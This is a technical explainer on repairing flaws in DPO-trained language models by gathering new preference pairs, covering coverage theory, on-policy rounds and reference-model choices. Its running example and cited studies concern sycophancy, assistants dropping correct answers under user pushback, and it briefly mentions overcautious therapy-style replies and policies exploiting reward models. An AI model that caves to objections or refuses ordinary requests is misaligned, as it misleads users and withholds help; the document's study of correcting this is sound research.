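# Correcting flaws in directly optimized language models by collecting new preference pairs

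## How a preference-trained model is corrected without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The result is called a directly optimized policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts, in this case by writing. When such a model has a flaw, its developers have no reward model to fix, so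 they usually gather new preference pairs that bear on the flaw, often from the model's own outputs, and train again.

An assistant correctly answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra. The user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," and the assistant apologizes and switches to Sydney. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) sent the same objection to 13 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from five open model families after they had answered multiple-choice questions. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but the versions with further training gave up correct answers far more often. On the questions where the right option had the smallest lead, released assistants dropped it more than half the time, and Llama-3.1 Instruct did so nearly always.

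It is unclear how much DPO contributes to the flaw. In the Tülu-3 family, the DPO stage lowered the flaw's rate from the previous stage, but in OLMo-2 it raised it. The study could not isolate the ingredient responsible. Still, if DPO can either raise or lower the rate, the loss function alone is unlikely to be the cause, and the training pairs are an obvious place to look.

### How comparisons become a training loss

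A pretrained model only continues text, so developers first train it on examples of good responses until it answers requests. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model. DPO measures how far the trained model has moved from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model.

The labels then need a link to something a computer can optimize. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the judge's choice between two responses depends only on the gap between their rewards:

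$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If their rewards are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either. If the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 2, the judge chooses it about 88% of the time. For the flaw above, $x$ is the whole conversation up to and including the objection, $y_w$ keeps Canberra and $y_l$ switches to Sydney. Standard RLHF and DPO both rely on this assumption about how judges choose, although real judges sometimes violate it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

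In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the labels with this formula and then search for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two diverge, and $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model scores reliably only the sort of text it was trained on. Without the penalty, training would push the policy toward producing whatever odd text scores highest, and producing it every time.

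This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, a little algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big), \qquad \pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi_r$: the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down by its reward. Rafailov and colleagues then solved this equation for the reward:

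$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$ and drop the $Z(x)$ term, and every response has a score, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, that can stand in for its hidden reward. The DPO loss is smallest for the weights $\theta$ whose scores make the observed labels most probable:

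$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The implicit reward is the score $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is high for responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference model.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected response $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. While the trained model is still identical to the reference model, both implicit rewards $\hat r_\theta$ are zero and the weight is one half. The weight shrinks as the implicit reward of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one.

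A pair can be in the right order by implicit reward even when the model is still more likely to give the wrong reply. Suppose the reference model is nine times as likely to switch to Sydney as to keep Canberra, and training reduces that to three times. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit reward of the Canberra reply now exceeds that of the Sydney reply by $0.1\times\log 3$, or about 0.11, but the model still switches three times as often as it holds. A developer who watches only the implicit rewards can believe the flaw is gone when users still see it daily.

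### Repairing the scorer versus retraining the policy

Suppose first that the assistant was trained with RLHF, and that its reward model scores replies that apologize and abandon a correct answer above replies that stand by it. The developer can collect comparisons on such conversations, add them to the old ones and retrain only the reward model. Held-out pairs then show how often the new reward model ranks the firm reply higher, and whether it has become less accurate on other tasks, such as coding questions. The developer reruns the policy training only if these results are good. Otherwise, the developer discards the new reward model and the assistant stays unchanged.

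Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked this way at Anthropic. Tests on held-out pairs showed that their latest scorer agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from their earliest models but on only 67% of pairs from the newest ones, whose better responses were harder to tell apart. But crowdworkers' ratings of the finished assistants did not match what the scores predicted. In another experiment, the researchers split their data, trained a scorer on each half and optimized a policy against one of them. The two scorers gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the one held back. A scorer can therefore do well on held-out pairs and still misjudge the responses that a policy finds by training against it.

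DPO has no such stopping point. A developer can still inspect the learned preferences by computing the implicit reward for any pair from a few log-probabilities. But $\hat r_\theta$ depends only on the policy's probabilities, so raising the implicit reward of the Canberra reply relative to the Sydney reply requires changing the weights that generate the replies. The same weights generate the assistant's poems and SQL queries. Every correction therefore changes the whole model, and the developer learns about side effects (unintended changes in behavior) after making it.

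This difference is limited, since rerunning RLHF also changes the whole policy and can have side effects. A reward model lets developers test a correction with little compute before they retrain the policy, and it can label new responses without more human annotation. But it requires training another large model, and the reinforcement-learning stage is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can represent every set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can.

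Raheja and Pochhi compare RLHF and DPO by the approximations each makes. RLHF converts pairwise preferences into scores for individual responses, then relies on a reward model to score responses outside its training data. DPO still converts preferences into scores but has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. However, its KL penalty is only implicit. The penalty holds at the optimum of the loss but does not restrain the model during training, which they say is why DPO overfits more easily than RLHF.

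In practice, developers who optimize directly on preferences often still use a scorer to judge responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained chat models at Meta with DPO on pairs ranked by an off-the-shelf reward model. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) kept a scorer alongside the policy and updated it with each batch of new labels. The experiments on cost address whether this saves labels. Developers who use a scorer in these ways can repair and test it, but the repair doesn't affect the assistant until the assistant is trained on new pairs.

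### A correction round

A correction round is one cycle of sampling, labeling, training and testing.

Correction begins with identifying the flaw more precisely than a single "sycophancy rate" allows. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already deferred to claims in the original question, whereas giving in to objections arose in later training, so preference pairs built to correct one may do little to correct the other. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) graded 103,939 replies from eight models and found that the task explained far more of the variation in yielding than the model family did, and that the style of pressure explained almost nothing. On its hardest puzzles, two models gave way in 19.2% and 12.5% of cases with reasoning off and never with reasoning at its maximum. Wording seemed to matter more in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language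 Models* (2026), where a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers and an explicit false claim changed 15–34%. It is therefore safer to vary both task and wording before deciding where the flaw occurs.

The developer next chooses prompts that bring out the known flaw, a practice called targeted recollection. In the running example, these are conversations in which the assistant has answered correctly and the user objects. A model could satisfy every label in a set made only of such conversations by never changing its answer, so the developer also needs conversations in which the first answer was wrong and the user is right to object.

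The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and the developer forms pairs from them. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, drew four responses per prompt and kept the best and the worst. Lanchantin and colleagues, working on math problems, picked one correct and one incorrect response at random and skipped any prompt whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. In one of their mixed runs, this excluded roughly half the math prompts. Similarly, the more often a model shows a flaw, the fewer usable pairs its own outputs yield. If the assistant switches to Sydney half the time, four samples contain both kinds of reply for 88% of prompts. That figure falls to 19% if it switches 95% of the time, and to 4% if it switches 99% of the time.

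A person, a reward model, another language model or a rule must then label the pairs. A rule is enough for questions with a known answer, since it can check, for example, whether the final answer is still Canberra. Open questions are harder to judge, and a judge that favors agreeable replies will prefer the flawed response. The judge's instructions also affect the labels. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harmful output to pick the more harmful of two responses, so that conversations would explore bad behavior. The resulting data showed what to avoid but contained little on what a good answer to a difficult request looks like. Earlier in the project, many of their models responded to any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy.

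After training on the pairs, the developer checks the target behavior in the model's replies to fresh prompts, preferably using a different judge from the one that labeled the data, as *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) does. The developer then tests other behaviors, starting with the one most closely related to the target. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models don't have enough space to finish reasoning, suppressing their tendency to cave in also suppresses their tendency to correct real mistakes, but that the two tendencies can be separated when replies can run to full length. A round of training that seems successful on short replies may therefore have made the model stubborn.

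Skills unrelated to the training data can also get worse. After Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO on ordinary chat prompts alone, the model's accuracy on a math benchmark fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, while its win rate on a chat benchmark nearly doubled. Someone checking only the chat scores would have missed the decline in math.

### Choices that decide the outcome

Two developers can follow the same steps and end up with quite different models, because the round leaves several settings open.

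Preference pairs can differ in where their responses come from. An on-policy pair consists of responses sampled from the model in training or a recent version of it. An off-policy pair comes from other models, people or much older versions. The argument for on-policy pairs is that preference data become outdated as the model changes. Singhal and colleagues give the example of labels on responses of a certain length, which provide little information about a policy that has since learned to write longer ones. On-policy pairs also show how the assistant actually gives in, including its apologies, while off-policy pairs can contain responses it never writes, such as a polite reply that keeps to the original answer and explains why. Coverage theory addresses this difference by studying how well the sampled responses include those whose probabilities must change.

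The mix of prompts also matters. With targeted prompts, the label budget (the number of judgments a correction may use) goes toward the flaw, while with general prompts most of it goes elsewhere, but they also preserve the model's other behavior. Lanchantin and colleagues got 57.3% on the math benchmark when they trained on chat and math prompts together, with no loss on the chat benchmarks. This supports mixing targeted and general prompts, but they were trying to improve two broad skills, and a narrow repair may need a different ratio.

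The developer can either continue training the current, flawed model or go back to the SFT checkpoint and train on old and new pairs together. Xu and colleagues went back. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also restarted the policy from its initial checkpoint in each of three iterations. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) instead begins its rounds from a model already trained with DPO. Continuing takes less training and needs only the new pairs. Restarting requires a full training run, but it lets the developer remove the old pairs that caused the flaw, rather than try to outweigh them with new ones. Restarting also requires mixing the remaining old pairs with the new ones, because the model would otherwise lose everything else it had learned from them.

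The choice of reference model looks like a technicality and isn't one. Some developers keep the SFT model as reference throughout. Others promote the latest model to reference after each round, as *AIPO* (2024) does with newly sampled pairs and *sDPO* (2024) does with successive portions of an existing dataset. The formula for the optimal policy shows what this does. If every round reached its optimum exactly, $K$ rounds with a refreshed reference would give

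$$\pi_K \;\propto\; \pi_0\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_K}{\beta}\Big)$$

Three rounds with the same reward are thus equivalent to one round with a third of the penalty. Each round keeps the model close to the previous round's model, but its total distance from the SFT model keeps growing.

Refreshing the reference model also changes how strongly the loss corrects a flaw learned from earlier pairs. Suppose those pairs raised the implicit reward of the Sydney reply to 2 above that of the Canberra reply. A new pair that prefers Canberra starts with a weight of 0.88 if the old reference is kept. If the flawed model becomes the reference, the weight starts at 0.5, because implicit rewards are measured relative to the reference and so all return to zero.

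Experiments have not settled whether the reference model should stay fixed or be updated every iteration. On math problems, Lanchantin and colleagues saw response lengths collapse and performance fall when they kept it fixed. *AIPO* reports that responses grew longer and less informative when the reference was updated every iteration. The tasks and judges differed, so the results hardly contradict each other, but anyone who changes this setting should monitor response length.

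### Batches or a continuous stream

Developers run correction rounds at very different speeds. In iterative DPO, they sample a whole batch of responses, label it, and train on it before sampling again with the new model. In online DPO, the current model writes two responses, a judge picks one, and the weights change before the model writes the next pair. Lanchantin and colleagues compare these methods by $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Online DPO has $s=1$, while ordinary offline DPO, which uses a dataset collected once in advance, has $s=\infty$. Iterative DPO refreshes once per pass through the batch. They also tried values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online.

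The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies iterative DPO as an on-policy method. Strictly, this is true only of the first update after each data refresh, because by the end of a large batch the model is training on responses it might no longer generate.

For repair work, the practical difference is mostly who can judge the pairs. At $s=1$ the labels have to arrive within the training loop, which in effect rules out human judges. Working in batches leaves time for people to label the pairs. It also lets the developer read the pairs before training on them and test the model before starting another round, which restores a little of the control a separate reward model would have given.

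### Where the method comes from

The loop predates DPO and began outside language modeling. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, taught programs to steer a car in a racing game by imitating a human player. A program that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because its mistakes lead to situations the expert never met. Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in the situations that result, adds the answers to all earlier data and retrains. Bai and colleagues brought a similar loop to chat assistants in 2022. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare replies from updated models, mixed the new comparisons with the old and trained new reward models and policies.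 Xu and colleagues introduced iterative DPO at the end of 2023, and a second iteration raised their model's win rate on an instruction-following benchmark from 50.2% to 53.6%. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes how Guo and colleagues followed in 2024 with online DPO, which uses a language model as the judge at every training step. These later methods lose a useful feature of DAgger, whose expert supplies the right action. A judge of preference pairs can only rank the sampled replies, so if they all name Sydney as Australia's capital, the labels cannot supply the correct answer, Canberra.

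## What theory says about coverage of the flawed behavior

A preference label compares two responses and carries no information about a third. Suppose the user has just objected to Canberra and the assistant can reply in three ways: A stands by Canberra, B switches to Sydney, and C tells the user to look it up. The developer collects thousands of pairs, all of them comparing A with B. Training could then produce either of these two models:

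| | A (Canberra) | B (Sydney) | C (look it up) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| First model | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Second model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both models write A four times as often as B, while the reference model writes them equally often. On these pairs, the DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio of A to B has changed from the reference model's, so both models have the same loss. Yet the first model usually gives the right answer, while the second gives it half as often as before training and avoids the question three-quarters of the time. The KL penalty in RLHF would differ between the two models because it averages over everything a model writes, including C.

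*C2-DPO* (2025) attributes the problem to the loss supplying only one equation for the two unknown probabilities in each pair. The solutions form a line that includes points where both probabilities fall toward zero. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this "likelihood underdetermination" and traces it to an oversimplified regularizer, the part of the loss meant to keep the model near the reference. Restoring the full regularizer would determine every probability, but computing it requires going through all possible responses, so the method has to approximate it.

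Real training starts at the reference model and moves in small steps, so the point it reaches on that line isn't random. But the loss doesn't rule out the bad points, and researchers have seen chosen and rejected responses both become less likely during training.

### Global and partial coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *The Importance of Online Data*. Offline contrastive methods, which train on a fixed set of pairs with DPO or a similar loss, need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

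In their setting the responses in the pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage means that some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\qquad\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ that training could produce.}$$

If training could produce a policy that always gives one particular reply, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least 1 divided by the reference model's probability of that reply. This minimum is 5 for reply C above, and a million for a reply that the reference model writes once in a million samples. Partial coverage requires the same bound, but only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

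Their proof that DPO needs the global condition again uses three replies, of which the reference model writes only two. It starts with the best policy and lowers the implicit reward of both covered replies by 0.01. Every pair in the data still has exactly the right reward gap. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, this multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third reply. The reference model never writes that reply, so the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

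RLHF can work with narrower coverage because its KL penalty applies to the model's own samples. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-M$ and $M$, no policy can gain more than $2M$ in reward over the reference model. The trained policy must do at least as well as the reference model on reward minus the KL penalty, which is weighted by $\beta$. The reference model's penalty is zero, so the trained policy's KL divergence from it cannot exceed $2M/\beta$. The data therefore only needs to cover policies within that divergence of the reference model.

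That distance can be very large, though. With $M=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the limit is 20, so a policy can stay within the limit even if it always gives a reply that the reference model writes twice in a billion samples. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their partial-coverage constant can grow exponentially, but they assume it stays reasonable.

The result also doesn't apply directly to correction rounds. "Online" here means ordinary RLHF with a reward model trained on the same fixed pairs, and nobody collects new preferences. Song and colleagues leave DPO with fresh labels to future work. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that the counterexample only shows that a bad policy fits the data, and that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output it. Neither point undermines the modest claim from the opening example that pairs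 do not restrain behavior they do not contain.

Song and colleagues propose a practical remedy called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, it computes the ordinary DPO loss on stored pairs, samples fresh responses from the current model, and uses them to estimate and penalize the KL divergence from the reference model. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. It still fell short of RLHF with a reward model. A developer fixing a flaw can use HyPO to limit drift on the sampled prompts without labeling the fresh responses, but it adds no information about which replies are good among those the preference data doesn't cover.

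Preference pairs can't cover every exact reply, since nobody can sample every wording. Song and colleagues tested whether features shared between responses can make up for this. In a synthetic problem, they described 100 responses by 16 features each and trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which appeared in none of the pairs, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses that did appear. When they removed the shared features, so that a label on one response gave no information about another, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. So pairs about Canberra can help with other capitals, provided that the model represents the two situations similarly.

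### Why each round can improve the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, take up the case of DPO in rounds with fresh labels. They describe each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a fixed list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, and let training change only the weights $\theta$ in

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

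Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and also the reference throughout. The target $\theta^*$ is the solution of the RLHF objective and lies within distance $R$ of the start. In each round the developer trains on one on-policy pair for each of $n$ prompts.

They define coverage through features. A pair gives information about a feature only if its two replies differ in that feature, so coverage depends on how much the features vary among a model's replies to the same prompt. The coverage constant $C$ is the smallest number such that every combination of features has at most $C$ times as much variance among the target model's replies as among the sampled model's. Suppose one feature is 1 if the reply stands by Canberra and 0 otherwise. If a model stands by Canberra with probability $p$, the feature's variance is $p(1-p)$. If the sampled model does so 1% of the time and the target 50%, the variances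 are 0.0099 and 0.25, so $C$ is at least 25.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst such constant among models at distance $r$ or less from the target. It grows with $r$ and can be as large as $e^{2r}$. Kim and colleagues show that, with high probability, one round takes a model from distance $r_k$ to at most $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

and $A$ collects the remaining factors. A round that brings the model closer to the target thus improves coverage for the next round, even at the same batch size. Take $R=5$, the worst case $C(r)=e^{2r}$, and a batch just large enough for the first round to halve the distance. Ignoring slowly changing logarithms, the bound then gives:

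| Rounds completed | Distance from target | Coverage constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 148 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 1.03 |

Almost all the progress comes in the first three rounds. After that, coverage is nearly perfect, and only a larger batch can reduce the error further. If the developer had drawn all four batches from the starting model, the same formula would give a distance of 1.25.

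The batch also has a minimum size. With a quarter of the labels per round, the first line of the calculation gives a distance of 5 again, so the theorem guarantees no improvement, however many rounds follow. Under the theorem, many tiny rounds therefore can't replace one adequate first round. Kim and colleagues find that if coverage worsens fast enough with distance, the best schedule uses most labels at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the aim is precision.

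### What a given precision costs

Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method limited to pairs from the starting model needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, where $C$ now means the coverage constant at the start, $C(R)$. On-policy DPO needs a total on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ pairs when coverage is the bottleneck. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, these come to $10{,}000\,C$ and $4.6\,C$, with constants omitted. Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance between weights, so 0.01 does not mean that the flaw appears in 1% of replies.

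The ratio of about 2,200 is a best case. The full on-policy total is the larger of two terms, $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, and the second does not shrink when coverage improves. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, again with constants omitted, the orders are:

| $R$ | $C$ | Pairs from the starting model only | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 100 million | 250,000 |
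| 10 | 1 million | 10 billion | 6.9 million |

On-policy sampling saves a factor of 4 in the first row, 400 in the second and about 1,400 in the third. The saving is largest when the starting model covers the target badly.

These figures are too low to use as label budgets. With $\beta$ near $1/R$, as Kim and colleagues assume, the known constants in $A$ multiply the batch size by about 2,800. Under the usual Euclidean distance, 100 features multiply it by at least another 10,000. The theorem is useful for showing how the required batch size changes with coverage and precision.

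Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler for which the number of pairs needed does not depend on $C$. Before training, it computes a fixed mixture of prompts and responses whose features vary in every direction, a standard idea from experimental design. Each batch then takes half its pairs from the current model and half from this mixture. Two rounds are enough, because the first brings the model close enough to the target to provide good coverage for the second. The number of pairs is of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, so higher precision still requires more pairs, and the error measure gives less weight to features that rarely vary in the target's replies. The method also needs a known feature list and a separate calculation for every prompt. Nobody has such a list for sycophancy in a large language model, and the paper's experiments do not test the sampler.

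Kim and colleagues tested plain on-policy DPO on a summarization task, running five rounds with a small open model and a larger reward model as judge. The on-policy model kept improving, while a comparison model trained for five passes over the first round's pairs stopped improving early and then declined. The on-policy model received five times as many labeled pairs, so the test doesn't separate the effect of fresher samples from that of more labels. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, on-policy DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds. Three passes of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%, which beat the first on-policy round. Other experiments have found cases where on-policy data did worse.

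If the developer refreshes the reference model after each round, the rewards of successive rounds add up, and Kim and colleagues warn that the model eventually always gives its top-scoring reply. In their experiments, one such method, which trains on differences in reward, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a related sequence of updates and finds that the share of prompts to which its coverage guarantee applies falls as approximation errors accumulate. The drop depends on the sum of the square roots of each round's error, multiplied by the square root of the base model's coverage constant. With a constant of 100 and a KL error of 0.0001 per round, one reasonable setting of the bound loses 20 percentage points of prompts each round and guarantees nothing after five.

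### How few pairs show a rare flaw

Many flaws that developers want to fix are rare, so a random pair of samples seldom contrasts a flawed reply with a sound one. If a flaw appears in a share $p$ of samples, the probability of such a pair is $2p(1-p)$. This is twice the variance $p(1-p)$ from the Canberra feature, so the probability and Kim and colleagues' coverage measure the same thing.

| Share of flawed samples | Contrasting pairs in 10,000 |
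|---|---|
| 5% | 950 |
| 2.5% | 488 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 0.1% | 20 |

A developer who samples 10,000 pairs on ordinary prompts for a flaw with $p=0.1\%$ gets about 20 useful pairs. Targeted prompts that bring out the flaw 5% of the time yield about 950. The yield falls as training corrects the flaw. Once the flaw's rate on those same prompts has dropped from 5% to 1%, the next 10,000 pairs include only 198 useful ones, and the developer needs harder prompts or more pairs for the model to keep learning at the same pace.

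This is consistent with the finding that on-policy coverage improves each round, because the coverage constant compares the current model with the target, and a good target also shows the flaw very rarely. The shortage of flawed replies affects the bound through the factor $A$, which contains $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest variance that any combination of features has among the target's own replies. If the target still shows the flaw once in 10,000 replies and one feature records it, $\lambda$ is at most 0.0001. The required batch then grows by a factor of 10,000 or more, which can make the labels unaffordable even when coverage is excellent.

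Sampling more replies per prompt makes each prompt more likely to produce a flawed reply, but the judge must still read just as many replies to find one. With 64 replies per prompt and $p=0.1\%$, about 6% of prompts produce at least one flawed reply, and the judge reads an average of a thousand replies for every flawed one. Only better prompts or a filter that takes little compute, such as a rule that finds likely failures before the judge sees them, can change that ratio.

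An average rate also doesn't show how the flaw is distributed across prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behavior. An average of 0.1% could mean that 2% of prompts bring out the flaw 5% of the time and the rest never do. Random sampling would then yield about 19 pairs in 10,000 where only one reply is flawed, and targeted collection would have to find that 2% of prompts. The same average could also mean that the model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. Random sampling would then yield no such pairs, because both replies to the bad prompts would be flawed.

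Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. A flaw that occurs once in a million queries will probably not show up in a test of ten thousand, but would occur about a thousand times in a billion. A developer can use their forecasts to anticipate such a flaw, but must still find prompts that produce it often enough to label.

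### Good replies the model never writes

A judge can rank only the replies that the model writes, so new samples don't help until they include the good reply. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves how long this can last, using an example with only two responses in which the starting model rarely gives the better one. Online DPO, with one new pair per round, can then fail with constant probability for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A small $\beta$ permits a large change in behavior, so the target behavior can be very different from anything the model currently writes. The same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO.

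Kim and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this. Their minimum batch size grows with $C$ because the first batch has to be large enough to include the good reply by chance. Xie and colleagues instead add an exploration bonus to the loss, which lowers the probability of the reference model's typical replies and leaves more for others. In a first experiment, their method matched other DPO variants with significantly less preference data. The bonus is risky for a narrow repair because most of the reference model's typical replies are fine and the developer would like to keep them.

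A simpler remedy is to write the missing reply, or take it from another model, and put it in an off-policy pair. DPO will still score it relative to the reference model. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that an optimal DPO policy gives zero probability to any response in the data that has zero probability under the reference model. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the size of the probability matters. Suppose the reference model writes the Sydney reply a million times as often as the Canberra one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the two become equally likely once the implicit reward of the Canberra reply is higher by $0.1\times\ln 10^6$, or about 1.4. Under Bradley-Terry, that difference corresponds to a judge preferring Canberra 80% of the time. A few well-chosen off-policy pairs can therefore supply the reply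 that on-policy sampling misses, though the theory doesn't guarantee that the model will generalize from them.

### Where the assumptions fail

All the guarantees for DPO so far assume Bradley-Terry preferences. But individual judges show cycles in their preferences, and judges also disagree with each other. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the different types of annotator who produced them. DPO then treats a split vote as a moderate reward gap. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 60:40 vote for the firm reply multiplies its odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the minority's view nearly disappears.

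*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that if the assumption fails, DPO still moves probability toward responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. This is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the composition of the data. Coverage is also harder to secure without the assumption. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes DPO's regularizer to make training more cautious and studies it when the data cover only the policy the developer wants, but proves that covering that single policy cannot be enough for general preferences. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* requires the data to cover the target against any competing policy, and concludes that the coverage constant for a fixed dataset probably becomes extremely large in realistic cases. The case for collecting new pairs is therefore stronger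 when the assumption fails, even though Kim and colleagues' fast rate no longer follows.

Kim and colleagues also assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the target exactly. Gopalan and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, training can make the best reply less likely, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In their example, three replies have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a single weight $\theta$ sets their probabilities in the proportions $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ therefore makes the first reply more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If most pairs compare the first reply with the third, the labels favor the first, so training raises $\theta$ and the best reply loses probability. If most pairs compare the first with the second, training lowers $\theta$ and the best reply gains probability.

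The starting model gives each reply a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with a constant of 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. Song and colleagues proved it sufficient by assuming that DPO has learned the rewards accurately on the data, which is impossible with this one weight. A large language model is far more flexible, but a batch dominated by one kind of comparison could still push it the wrong way on another, so it is risky to collect whichever contrasts are easiest to find.

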